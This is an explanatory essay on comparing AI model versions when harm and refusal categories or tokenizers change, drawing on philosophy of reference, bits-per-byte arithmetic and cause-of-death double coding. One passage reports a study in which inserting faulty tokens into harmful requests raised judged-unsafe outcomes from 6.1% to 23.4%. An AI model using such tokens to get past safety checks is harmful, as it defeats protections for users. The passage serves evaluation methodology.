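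Kitcher defines a term's *reference potential* as the set of events that can fix what people refer to when they use it. Such an event might be an encounter with a sample, or a decision to use the term for whatever fits a description. In *Genes* he lists three aims scientists may have when using a word: to refer to what others refer to, to refer to a natural kind, and to refer to something they can specify. These aims can conflict, and the same scientist may follow different ones at different times.

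The weak point of this account is determining what a term refers to on a given occasion. Kitcher chooses the referent that best explains why the speaker said what he did. But Priestley thought the gas he breathed and the air without phlogiston were the same, so some of his remarks have two good explanations.

Deciding whether a category still refers to the same thing is easier for an evaluator than for a historian, because the evaluator writes the prompts and knows whether they included a policy definition of "harmful". Evaluators should keep replies collected with such a definition in a separate series from replies collected without one.

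A reference potential can also change one piece at a time. Kitcher notes that after enough changes it may have nothing in common with the original, even though the stages in between overlapped with both. Similarly, a developer that edits its harm policy slightly with every release could end up with a definition of harm that shares nothing with the first. An evaluator should therefore compare the latest definition with the first one as well as with the one before it.

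Some work on phlogiston puts less weight on reference. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that phlogiston theory partly captured the causal structure of the world and that some of its central terms can count as referring, but that successful reference is not the key to defending scientific realism. In *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, Schurz and Votsis put the old and new classifications in a common format and find substantial structural continuity between them. An evaluator can look for similar continuity when it is unclear what a label refers to. If two versions draw the line for "harmful" in different places but rank the same comments in the same order, from compliments to death threats, much of the category's structure has survived the change.

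### Categories that cut across each other

Thomas Kuhn doubted Putnam's view that reference stays fixed, and denied that "water" had always referred to H2O. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he recalled that he and Paul Feyerabend had each claimed in 1962 that when the meanings of scientific terms change with a theory, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. They called such theories incommensurable.

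Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, narrowed the claim to kind terms (roughly, nouns that can take "a" or "an") and to the areas where two classifications differ. Under his no-overlap principle, two kind terms cannot apply to the same thing unless one is a species of the other. No dog is also a cat, for example, so people who met an animal that was both would have to redesign part of their classification rather than just add a word. Kuhn's more realistic example is the duck-billed platypus.

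Kuhn's astronomical example is an earlier change in the word "planet". Followers of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, counted seven planets: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Followers of Copernicus dropped the Sun and the Moon and added the Earth, which made six. The two groups share five members, and neither contains the other. Kuhn concluded that the Copernican statement "planets travel around the sun" cannot be expressed in Ptolemaic terms, because adding the Copernican kind to the Ptolemaic vocabulary would create two overlapping kinds.

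Kuhn was writing about statements, but evaluators can also use his condition to test whether totals are comparable. They need a sample of cases labelled under both schemes. If every new category draws its cases from a single old one, the new scheme has only subdivided the old categories, and adding up the parts gives the old totals. If all the cases in each old category go into a single new one, the new scheme has merged old categories. The evaluator can then compute the new totals from the old but not the reverse, so the comparison has to use the new, coarser categories. Neither set of totals can be computed from the other when cases from one old category go to several new ones and at least one of those also receives cases from elsewhere.

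This invented table shows how the same 100 comments come out under an old scheme and two possible replacements.

| Comments | Number | Old scheme | Nested new scheme | Cross-cutting new scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 10 | harmful | severe harm | unsafe |
| Mild insults | 30 | harmful | mild harm | uncivil |
| Swearing at nobody | 20 | harmless | harmless | uncivil |
| Everything else | 40 | harmless | harmless | acceptable |

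The old scheme labels 40 comments harmful. The nested scheme labels 10 comments severely harmful and 30 mildly harmful, so an evaluator who has only the new totals can add them to recover the old one. The cross-cutting scheme labels 10 comments unsafe, 50 uncivil and 40 acceptable. Even an evaluator who knows that every unsafe comment used to be labelled harmful and every acceptable one harmless can conclude only that the old harmful total was between 10 and 60, because the uncivil comments could have had either label.

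The 2006 definition of "planet" also created a category, dwarf planets, that combined one body from the old list of planets with two from outside it. The old total of nine therefore can't be calculated from the new totals of eight planets and three dwarf planets alone. Astronomers can still recover it because they know that Pluto was the one on the old list. An evaluator who has kept the model's replies can likewise relabel them under the other scheme. If there are too many to relabel, the evaluator can make an estimate using a crosswalk, which shows how the cases in each old category are distributed over the new ones.

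Going back to the cases in this way is consistent with Kuhn's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he repeatedly insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared. A historian can learn the Ptolemaic classification and use it correctly. Kuhn says that this makes her bilingual rather than a translator, and that she must always remember which community she is talking to. For an evaluator, that means keeping both sets of definitions and stating beside every figure which set was used.

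The no-overlap principle applies to schemes that give each reply exactly one label, where the cases in a new category have to come from the existing ones. It does not hold when evaluators allow several labels per reply, because they can add a new label without changing the others. For example, a reply can be both medical advice and harmful.

It also helps to know why the categories changed. McDowell (2025) reads the later Kuhn as holding that we understand an old vocabulary by recognising the problems its classification was meant to solve. A team deciding which comments to hide and a team training a model to be polite may have good reasons to sort the same comments differently. If the purpose has changed along with the categories, the old totals may no longer be useful, even if an evaluator can recover them.

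### If every connection matters

Kuhn confined the problem to the places where classifications differ. Meaning holists, by contrast, hold that a word's meaning depends on its connections with all the other words and beliefs of the person who uses it. "Harmful" is connected with "insult", "insult" with "joke", and so on with no obvious place to stop. If all these connections contribute to meaning, changing one belief changes the meaning of every word. Fine-tuning usually changes many of a model's tendencies, so on this view no word would have the same meaning in any two versions.

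Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this consequence the centre of their case against holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). If holism is true, two people can hardly ever share a belief or even disagree, because to disagree, one must deny exactly what the other asserts. Psychologists could not generalise about people who believe that it is raining, because no two such people would believe quite the same thing. Fodor and Lepore argued that these consequences are bad enough that holism needs very good arguments, and that the existing ones are poor, but they did not claim to have proved it false.

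One reply is that meanings only have to be similar. This matches how people talk, but Fodor and Lepore objected that it assumes what it is meant to explain. To find that two versions share 90 of the 100 connections between "harmful" and other words, we have to identify the same connections in both, which requires those other words to have kept their meanings. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 with a measure of similarity based on the distances among each network's own internal states, so the states don't have to be matched one by one.

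Another reply is that only some connections belong to the meaning. "Bachelors are unmarried" might be part of what "bachelor" means, while "bachelors eat a lot of toast" is just a belief about them. Quine had argued that no principled line separates the two. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to decide which assumptions help define a scientific term, but argues that this vagueness does not normally affect what the term refers to. Two people can disagree about whether an apology is part of the definition of a refusal and still count the same replies as refusals, as long as the model apologises every time it refuses.

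An evaluator can make holism manageable by checking only the connections on which the comparison depends. If a website hides every comment that a model labels harmful, the evaluator can check how the model connects "harmful" with threats, insults and harassment, and ignore unrelated topics such as food. The purpose of the evaluation determines which connections to check, so the evaluator does not need a general theory of which connections make up a meaning.

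### Whole languages and local failures

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that it makes no sense to suppose that two groups could have such different concepts that neither could translate the other at all, an idea Kuhn and Feyerabend had encouraged. A different conceptual scheme would have to be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we cannot translate. Davidson thought we cannot understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. For example, we know what it takes for "Es regnet" to be true because we can state the condition in a language we already speak.

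Davidson considered whether we could identify an untranslatable language through a series of translations. We might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even if we could not. He replied that we would need a reason to believe that the Saturnians really were translating, and that if they said they were, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. His reply also applies to a proposal to let each version of a model interpret its successor, because an evaluator who cannot check the latest version's words directly has to trust every interpretation in the series.

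Many philosophers find the conclusion too strong, since there might be a language that we could never recognise as one. Thomas Nagel objected that people who never developed beyond a mental age of nine could use the same argument to conclude that there were no concepts beyond their own. The objection is serious, but it hardly affects comparisons between model versions that answer in ordinary English.

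Davidson's remarks on partial failure in translation are more useful to an evaluator. He allowed that one language may have a simple word where another has none. We can describe such a gap clearly when it is small, because successful translation around it shows us where it is. That is another reason to check that two versions agree on plainer words, such as "insult", before comparing their use of "harmful".

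Davidson also warned against judging by vocabulary whether a concept has changed. He imagined himself as a Minister of Scientific Language who tells a man to stop talking about emotions and talk about bodily states instead. The man obeys, but for all the minister knows, he uses the new phrases to mean exactly what he meant by the old ones. Similarly, a developer may rename refusals "safe completions" without changing anything else, or keep the word "refusal" while changing what it refers to.

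### Changing the subject

Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, a method he called explication. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that people who ask a question in everyday terms want that question answered, and that an answer in Carnap's terms answers a different one. This objection does not depend on any difficulty in translating. *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* (McPherson and Plunkett, 2021) explains how Herman Cappelen extended the worry to every proposal that gives an existing word a new meaning.

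Cappelen thinks the worry is often misplaced. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* he argues that a word's *intension*, roughly what it picks out in any situation, can change while people go on talking about the same topic. "Family" is one of his examples. People who disagree about what families are may apply the word to different households, but it would be odd to tell them they are discussing different subjects.

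Sundell's *Changing the Subject* (2020) argues that this answers only one version of Strawson's objection. As Cappelen reports it, the complaint is that a theorist needs to know what makes the topic the same, and one candidate is the job the word does for its users. Cappelen replies that people sometimes redefine a word because they want it to do a different job. He doubts that anything has to stay the same. In his view, a topic lasts because of the causal history that connects its stages, and partly because of what people in a conversation will accept as the same topic, given their interests. Sawyer's *The role of concepts in fixing language* objects that we cannot explain how a topic continues without concepts, which Cappelen's theory leaves out.

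McPherson and Plunkett focus on what it would be useful to mean by "topic continuity", more than on what it really is. They propose three kinds of continuity, each of which comes in degrees: people still communicate without confusion, the word still represents the same things, and people still draw the same inferences from it. How much each kind counts and how much continuity is enough depend on the interests of the people in the conversation.

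This is sensible, but it is risky when the people in the conversation have a stake in the result. A company that wants to announce a fall in harmful replies benefits from treating the old and new definitions as continuous, and its critics may benefit from treating them as different. Before anyone sees the scores, the evaluator should decide how much continuity the comparison needs.

### A new definition of "refusal"

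Suppose a developer used to count a reply as a refusal if it withheld anything the user had asked for. Under a new definition, only replies that give no help at all count. Partly helpful replies go into a new category called "safe completion", together with full answers that include a warning. The reported refusal rate is 20% for the old version and 12% for the new one. (The case is invented.)

On Putnam's view, the two figures measure the same thing if both definitions were attempts to describe one thing. That could be true if raters always ignored partly helpful replies, regardless of their guidelines, and the policy team has only corrected the wording. The evaluator could check the old labelled replies to see whether they did. If the raters followed the guidelines, the team has changed what "refusal" refers to. On Kitcher's view, the word could have referred to different things on different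 occasions, so the evaluator would also need to know which guidelines the raters had each time.

By Field's standard, a claim must hold under both definitions, so the evaluator would score both versions under each and report a fall only if both comparisons show one. Under Kuhn's test, the difficulty is the "safe completion" category, which contains some replies that the old definitions counted as refusals and some that they counted as full answers. Adding its total to the new refusal total would overstate the refusal rate under the old definition, so the evaluator has to go back to the replies.

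A strict holist would never accept that "refused" means the same in both schemes. Someone who thinks that only certain inferential connections fix a word's meaning would check the inferences that readers are likely to draw. Both definitions support the inference "The model refused, so the user did not get everything", but only the new one supports "The model refused, so the user got nothing", which readers of the old figures should not have inferred. On Davidson's view, the evaluator could describe the change as either a new meaning or a new opinion about what refusing is, provided that the surrounding descriptions, such as "the reply leaves out the dose", have stayed the same.

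Strawson's standard is the strictest for anyone who wants to continue the old series, because people who asked whether the model still withholds things need an answer under the old definition. Cappelen's is the most lenient, since the developer and its users are clearly still talking about refusals. But sharing a topic doesn't justify subtracting one figure from the other. Astronomers from before and after the 2006 vote can both be talking about planets while disagreeing about Pluto, but the fall in the count from nine to eight doesn't mean that a planet disappeared. The drop from 20% to 12% is evidence of a change in the model only if the new version's replies also show a drop when someone labels them under the old definition.

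## Comparing versions that use different tokenizers

Labelling both versions' replies under one definition makes their refusal rates comparable, because the labeller reads text rather than tokens. Many other measurements count tokens, so a new tokenizer changes their unit of measurement.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Evaluators often measure how well it predicts a text by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, averaged over all the tokens, or by its perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss. Both therefore depend on how the text is split into tokens. Multiple-choice scores do too when the evaluator compares the probabilities of the possible answers instead of letting the model write one. Limits on the length of a reply or a reasoning trace are also set in tokens, as is the size of the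 context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and providers usually charge per token.

### Bits per byte

Dividing a model's total loss on a text by the number of bytes in the text gives bits per byte, which can be compared across tokenizers because the tokenizer doesn't change the number of bytes. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and other characters take up to four. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) credits bits per byte to Gao and colleagues in 2020.

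Suppose a tokenizer splits a text of B bytes into N tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each one taking account of the tokens before it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these numbers. Its negative logarithm is therefore a sum:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

L is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.693, so

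bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2).

L is also N times the loss per token, so the formula is equivalent to the one in *Byte Language Models* (2026), which multiplies tokens per byte by loss per token and divides by ln 2.

Here are invented results for two versions on the same 1,000-byte text.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.00 | 2.40 |
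| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss (nats) | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.692 |

The new version predicts the text better, since it gave the text as a whole a higher probability. Its perplexity is worse because its tokens cover five bytes each instead of four, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias in perplexity against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

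Both versions read the same 1,000 bytes, so comparing 500 nats with 480 directly would give the same ranking. The byte count matters when an evaluator combines different texts, but it can mislead in that case. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others, and that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes. An evaluator should therefore report each language separately.

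*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) puts first on its list of myths the claim, made in many papers, that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer. One reason for caution is that a model can spell the same string in several ways, for example with the token "Hello" or with "Hel" and "lo". *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) shows that the exact probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. The usual calculation counts only the tokenizer's standard split, so it overstates bits per byte, and the error may differ between versions. The error is probably small on ordinary text, since GPT-2 puts most of the probability of "Hello, world" on the standard split. The ranking in the table would reverse only if the old version put roughly 8% of its probability on other splits at every token while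 the new one put almost none there.

### Scoring labels and answers

A label's probability can reveal a change in the model even when the label stays the same, but a script can misread that probability if the tokenizer has changed. In another invented example, the old tokenizer has one token for "harmful" and one for "harmless", and the old version gives them probabilities of 0.36 and 0.54. The new tokenizer splits both words after "harm". The new version gives "harm" a probability of 0.90, so a script that reads only the first token will record 0.90 for both labels.

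The evaluator has to add "harm" to the prompt and read the probabilities of the next token. If these are 0.40 for "ful" and 0.60 for "less", and "harm" itself has a probability of 0.90, then "harmful" has a probability of 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and "harmless" has a probability of 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, the same as in the old version.

Spaces and word endings also need care. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a leading space. The evaluator should therefore add up the probabilities of all the forms that count as the same label. Word endings matter because "Yes" may be the start of a longer word, such as "Yesterday". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) derives a correction that accounts for how likely the next token is to begin a new word. With labels, it is simpler to require a fixed ending,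 such as a full stop, and include its probability in the product.

Long answers tend to have low probabilities because each is a product of more numbers below 1, so many scorers divide an answer's log probability by its length. If they measure length in tokens, a new tokenizer can change which answer scores highest. Suppose both versions give "photosynthesis" a log probability of −6 and "respiration" −4. The old tokenizer splits them into four tokens and two, so their averages are −1.5 and −2, and "photosynthesis" wins. The new one splits each into two, so the averages are −3 and −2, and "respiration" wins, although the probabilities haven't changed. Dividing by bytes (14 and 11) gives −0.43 and −0.36 for both versions. This stops the tokenizer from affecting the choice, though it doesn't make "respiration" the right answer. Altıntaş and colleagues score answers this way. *Objective vs. Search*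 uses bits per byte for whole texts but still averages per token in its grammar test, where the two sentences in a pair may have different numbers of tokens.

When an interface doesn't show probabilities, the evaluator can ask the same question many times in fresh sessions and count the labels. This avoids comparing tokens, but it is less precise. If the true rate is 36%, 400 samples from each version give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for one version and nearly 7 for the difference between two.

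Sampling also requires matching settings, which may no longer be possible. According to Anthropic's migration guide for its Claude models, the interface rejects any non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, so an evaluator whose old results used a temperature of zero would have to rerun the old version at the default. The interface also rejects prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the opening of the reply, such as "The comment is", so that the label comes next. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that this version always thinks before it answers. Its sampled label rates therefore average over many reasoning traces and are not comparable with label probabilities from a version that answered immediately.

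### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

Better arithmetic removes the tokenizer's effect on how the score is calculated, but the tokenizer also affects what the model learns during training. Altıntaş and colleagues measured this second effect by training 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and mix of data but different tokenizers. Each model had about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not counting those that represent its tokens. The tokenizers came from existing models, and their vocabularies ranged from 259 tokens to over 256,000.

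The test used easy questions, most of them in five languages, that native speakers had altered with typing errors, missing accents and similar changes. Compared with the unaltered questions, accuracy fell by an average of 17% with the most robust tokenizer and 27% with the least robust. On decorative Unicode lettering, 13 of the 14 models lost more than half their accuracy. The other lost only 11%, because its tokenizer first converts such letters to plain ones. Model size mattered less. With the same tokenizer, the average drop was 26% at 300 million parameters and 22% at 7 billion.

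The models differed in how much text they trained on, as well as in their tokenizers. Each trained on the same number of tokens, so those with longer tokens trained on more text, up to 471 gigabytes compared with 100 for the model that uses single bytes as tokens. But when Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, the differences in robustness remained.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested the TokSuite models and two other such collections, 159 models in all, on more ordinary benchmarks. The best and worst average scores differed by 4.5 percentage points among the TokSuite models, by up to 5.0 in the second collection, and by 1.7 to 3.8 in the third, depending on the language. Scores on one analogy test ranged from 36% to 82%, but this was the widest gap among dozens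 of benchmarks and is probably partly due to luck.

Lopardo and colleagues tried 29 measures of tokenizers, including how tightly a tokenizer packs text and how well its splits follow the parts of words. None reliably predicted scores across languages and collections, so an evaluator can't rely on these measures to subtract the effect of changing tokenizers. A larger vocabulary also makes the model larger, since every token needs its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The TokSuite models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters for this reason alone. All of these models are small, and some scored near chance, so the gaps may be different in the largest current systems.

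If a developer changes both the tokenizer and the training data and then reports a gain of 3 points, these experiments make it hard to attribute the gain to the data. A user choosing between the two versions doesn't need to know which change caused the gain, because the tokenizer comes with the model.

Developers sometimes replace the tokenizer of a finished model, often to process another language more efficiently. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), an adapted tokenizer cut the time for further training on Estonian by 26%, with mostly similar scores. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) builds the embedding for each new token by combining a few embeddings of tokens that the old and new vocabularies share. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used this method on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested the modified model without retraining.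 Its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 50.8 to 26.1, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 55.5 to 50.8.

Retraining can repair most of the damage from a tokenizer change, but some abilities recover less than others. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) added more than 80,000 tokens to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for Ukrainian, and the model's average score on one group of tasks fell from 78.2 to 77.3. In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026), a small Llama model with a new tokenizer recovered most of its general knowledge but scored only 30.6 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Models retrained with two other methods scored 62.8 and 58.5, close to the original model's score. A good result on a knowledge test is weak evidence that a model still follows instructions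 after a tokenizer change, and an evaluator who cares about refusals should test them directly.

### Tokens the model hardly knows

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often on different text. Some strings get their own token but rarely appear in the model's training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which some models could not repeat when asked.

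In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find such tokens automatically. Tokens that rarely appear in a model's training data tend to have embeddings that are similar to one another or close to zero. Land and Bartolo used these signs to rank each model's tokens, then prompted the model to repeat the 2% that seemed most likely to be under-trained. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% where it should have repeated it. These tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

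Two models can share a tokenizer and still fail on different tokens. For example, Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B. GPT-J used GPT-2's tokenizer but had different training data, and it failed on " SolidGoldMagikarp" where GPT-2 did not. Land and Bartolo also found that some strings caused trouble in Claude 2.1 but none did in the Claude 3 models, which fits other signs that Anthropic had changed the tokenizer.

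*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied a much broader test to ten open models, counting a token as faulty if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed, depending on the model. This does not show that the problem has grown since 2024, because a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Retraining changes the count even when the vocabulary stays the same size. Qwen3.6-27B failed on 31,040 tokens, and its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, failed on 29,451.

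Faulty tokens can distort safety scores as well. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and an AI judge rated 23.4% of the outcomes unsafe. When they split the faulty tokens in the same text into ordinary ones, the figure fell to 6.1%. If a new tokenizer splits an odd string in a test question, the new version may look safer for this reason alone. Coding tests are especially prone to this problem because they contain many unusual names. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that 44% of the under-trained tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 came from variable names and their parts.

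### A new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a new tokenizer, and warned that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as in Opus 4.6. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) found that a long system prompt took 7,335 tokens in Opus 4.7 and 5,039 in Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46, which is above Anthropic's range. A 30-page PDF took only 1.08 times as many. An evaluator therefore cannot convert old token counts with a single factor, and has to measure the ratio on the kind of text used in the test.

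If the new tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, a 1,000-token limit holds only as much text as 741 tokens did before. A reply that used to take 900 tokens would be cut off before its final answer and marked wrong. A context window of the same size also holds less text. Anthropic kept the price at $5 per million input tokens, but text that used to cost $5 would now cost $6.75. In its migration guide, Anthropic advises developers to raise their output limits and retest any code that estimates token counts.

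Besides using a new tokenizer, Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort settings, which control how much work the model puts into a reply, so it would produce more tokens even with the old tokenizer. An evaluator can separate the two effects in visible replies by counting characters, but not in the thinking, because Opus 4.7 returns at most a summary of it. If thinking tokens rise by a third, the tokenizer alone could be the cause. The cause was easier to identify for images. Willison found that a large screenshot took three times as many tokens as before, then tried a small image, which took 314 instead of 310. He concluded that the new version's higher image resolution caused the increase.

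Claude Opus 5 has the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7, but a fixed token limit can still cut its replies short. Unlike Opus 4.7, it thinks by default, and the thinking counts towards the limit. The default effort is high for Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5, so an evaluator who sends both the same request without setting the effort is testing them under different conditions.

### What to hold constant

- **Text.** Give both versions the same bytes, including spaces and accents. Cut long documents at the same byte, not after the same number of tokens, so that both versions see the same context.
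- **Units.** Report loss in bits per byte, separately for each language, and divide answer scores by bytes.
- **Labels.** Score whole strings, with the same accepted spellings and the same ending.
- **Length limits.** Set them high enough that few replies reach them, and report how many do in each version. If the budget has to be tight, state whether it is equal in tokens, in text or in money.
- **Thinking and effort.** Set both explicitly. If the new version cannot switch thinking off, rerun the old one with thinking on.
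- **Sampling.** Use the same temperature and the same number of samples per question.
- **Unusual strings.** Ask each version to repeat the rare names and identifiers in the test, and report the score with and without the questions that contain a failure.
- **Images.** Shrink them to a size that both versions accept at full resolution.

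## Converting results between old and new categories

Two versions of a model can get scores that don't match, even with the same text and settings, because the evaluator's labels have changed. For example, a developer might switch from sorting replies into refusals and compliances to sorting them into refusals, partial answers and full answers. When relabelling every reply costs too much, or only the old totals survive, the evaluator has to convert the figures. The usual method is double coding, classifying the same material under both the old and the new scheme.

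Double coding needs labelled cases, because unlabelled ones cannot show that a labelling rule has changed. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove this for image recognition in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*. If two settings produce the same images but label them by different rules, no test on the images alone can identify the current rule better than a coin toss. Their system therefore takes the new definitions, which describe what has changed, and a few examples labelled under them, which show where the new boundary falls. An evaluator with a rewritten harm policy needs both for the same reason.

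### Deaths coded twice

Health statisticians have used double coding for decades. Most countries record causes of death with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The United States moved from the ninth revision, with about 5,000 categories, to the tenth, with about 8,000, for deaths from 1999 onwards. To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and classified them again under ICD-10. They managed this for 1,852,671 deaths, 80% of that year's total. For each cause they then calculated a comparability ratio:

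comparability ratio = deaths from the cause under ICD-10 / deaths from the cause under ICD-9

The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6982, so coding the same certificates under ICD-10 instead of ICD-9 gave about 30% fewer deaths from these causes. A certificate often lists several conditions, and the coding rules select one as the underlying cause. The ICD-10 rules treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than the ICD-9 rules did. If someone had a stroke and then pneumonia, the death is now more likely to count as a stroke death.

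Most of the apparent drop in influenza and pneumonia deaths between 1998 and 1999 comes from the change in categories. Recorded deaths fell 30.7%, from 91,871 to 63,686. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144, which reduces the drop to 0.7%. CDC's *Comparability Ratio*, a later page from the US health agency, gives a ratio of 0.6974, which makes almost no difference here.

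Alzheimer's disease had a ratio of 1.5536, based on 1996 deaths, but it quickly went out of date. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and put terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. ICD-10 counts nearly all of these deaths as Alzheimer's disease, so the ratio depends on the relative sizes of the two old categories. In 1996, Alzheimer's disease accounted for 21,397 deaths and presenile dementia for 11,877. By 1998, Alzheimer's deaths had risen only to 22,725, while presenile dementia deaths had reached 15,672. Multiplying the 1998 Alzheimer's total by the 1996 ratio gives about 35,300 deaths, but adding the two old categories gives about 38,400. Anderson and colleagues estimated that a ratio based on 1998 deaths would be at least 1.69, and that one based on 1999 deaths could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. Neither classification had changed over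 this period, but doctors had started writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often.

This matters even more for AI models, because one release can change the mix of replies far more than three years changed the mix of deaths.

Many cases can also change category even when the ratio is close to 1. The ratio for all cancers was 1.0068, although many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia and others moved out, some to HIV. CDC also warns that the published ratios may not suit figures for a particular age, race or sex, because causes of death differ between groups. Similarly, a ratio calculated from a general set of prompts may not suit medical questions.

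Small categories give imprecise ratios. Septicemia went from 17,791 deaths to 21,258, and the 95% confidence interval for its ratio is 1.19 to 1.20. Syphilis went from 33 deaths to 21, and its interval is 0.40 to 0.87.

Some cases never get a second code. The coding software rejected about 20% of the 1996 records, and staff had hand-coded only 13,703 of them by the time the results were published. The rejected records included rare causes and complications of surgery, so Anderson and colleagues left out the ratios for causes that the sample clearly covered badly. An AI judge that returns no label for an odd reply leaves the same gap, and odd replies are often the ones a new model version has started to produce.

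### A crosswalk for refusals

To apply the method to model versions, the evaluator gives both versions the same prompts and draws a random sample of replies from each. Coders then classify every sampled reply under the old definitions and again under the new ones. They should not see a reply's old label when they choose the new one, because a coder who has just written "refusal" may be reluctant to write "partial answer".

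At least two coders should label some of the same replies under each scheme, to show how often they disagree when the definitions stay the same. Suppose two coders label 200 replies under the old scheme, each calls 60 of them refusals, and they agree on 180, or 90%. Random labelling in those proportions would produce 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If coders disagree on one reply in ten under a single scheme, a similar number may seem to change category between schemes just because a different person read them.

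The next step is to build the crosswalk from these double-coded replies. Here is one for 1,000 replies from an old version, with invented numbers:

| Old label | Refusal (new) | Partial answer (new) | Full answer (new) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 180 | 120 | 0 | 300 |
| Compliance | 0 | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 180 | 180 | 640 | 1,000 |

Reading along the rows converts old totals into new ones. Suppose an even earlier version gave 400 refusals and 600 compliances, and only these totals survive. If its replies divided in the same proportions, it gave 240 refusals, about 211 partial answers and about 549 full answers under the new scheme.

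Converting new totals into old ones is riskier. For example, a new version gives 100 refusals, 500 partial answers and 400 full answers under the new scheme, and the evaluator wants to know how many of these replies the old scheme would have called refusals. The old version had 180 refusals under the new scheme and 300 under the old one, a comparability ratio of 0.6. Dividing 100 by 0.6 gives 167, but using the crosswalk gives 433. In the old version, all the refusals under the new scheme, two thirds of the partial answers (120 of 180) and none of the full answers counted as refusals under the old scheme. Applying these shares to the new version gives 100 + 333 + 0.

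Refusals fell from 300 to 167 by one method and rose to 433 by the other. The results differ because the ratio method scales up the new version's 100 refusals and ignores its partial answers. In the old version, for every three refusals under the new scheme, there were two partial answers that the old scheme also counted as refusals. Applying the same ratio to the new version adds only 67 to the 100. This is a more extreme form of the Alzheimer's problem, and the ratio is plainly wrong here because the new version has nearly three times as many partial answers as the old one.

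The crosswalk takes the 500 partial answers into account, but it assumes that they resemble the old version's partial answers, and they may not. The old version might have written partial answers when it was half refusing, while the developer trained the new one to answer everything except a dangerous detail. Even if all the new refusals and none of the full answers would count as refusals under the old definitions, any number of the partial answers might, so the total could be anywhere from 100 to 600. Refusals have fallen if fewer than 40% of the partial answers would count, and risen if more than 40% would.

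The only way to find out is to double code replies from the new version as well. Suppose coders check a random sample of 100 of its partial answers and find that 20 would count as refusals under the old definitions. The estimate is then 100 refusals plus a fifth of the 500 partial answers, or 200 in total, well below both the old version's 300 and the crosswalk's 433.

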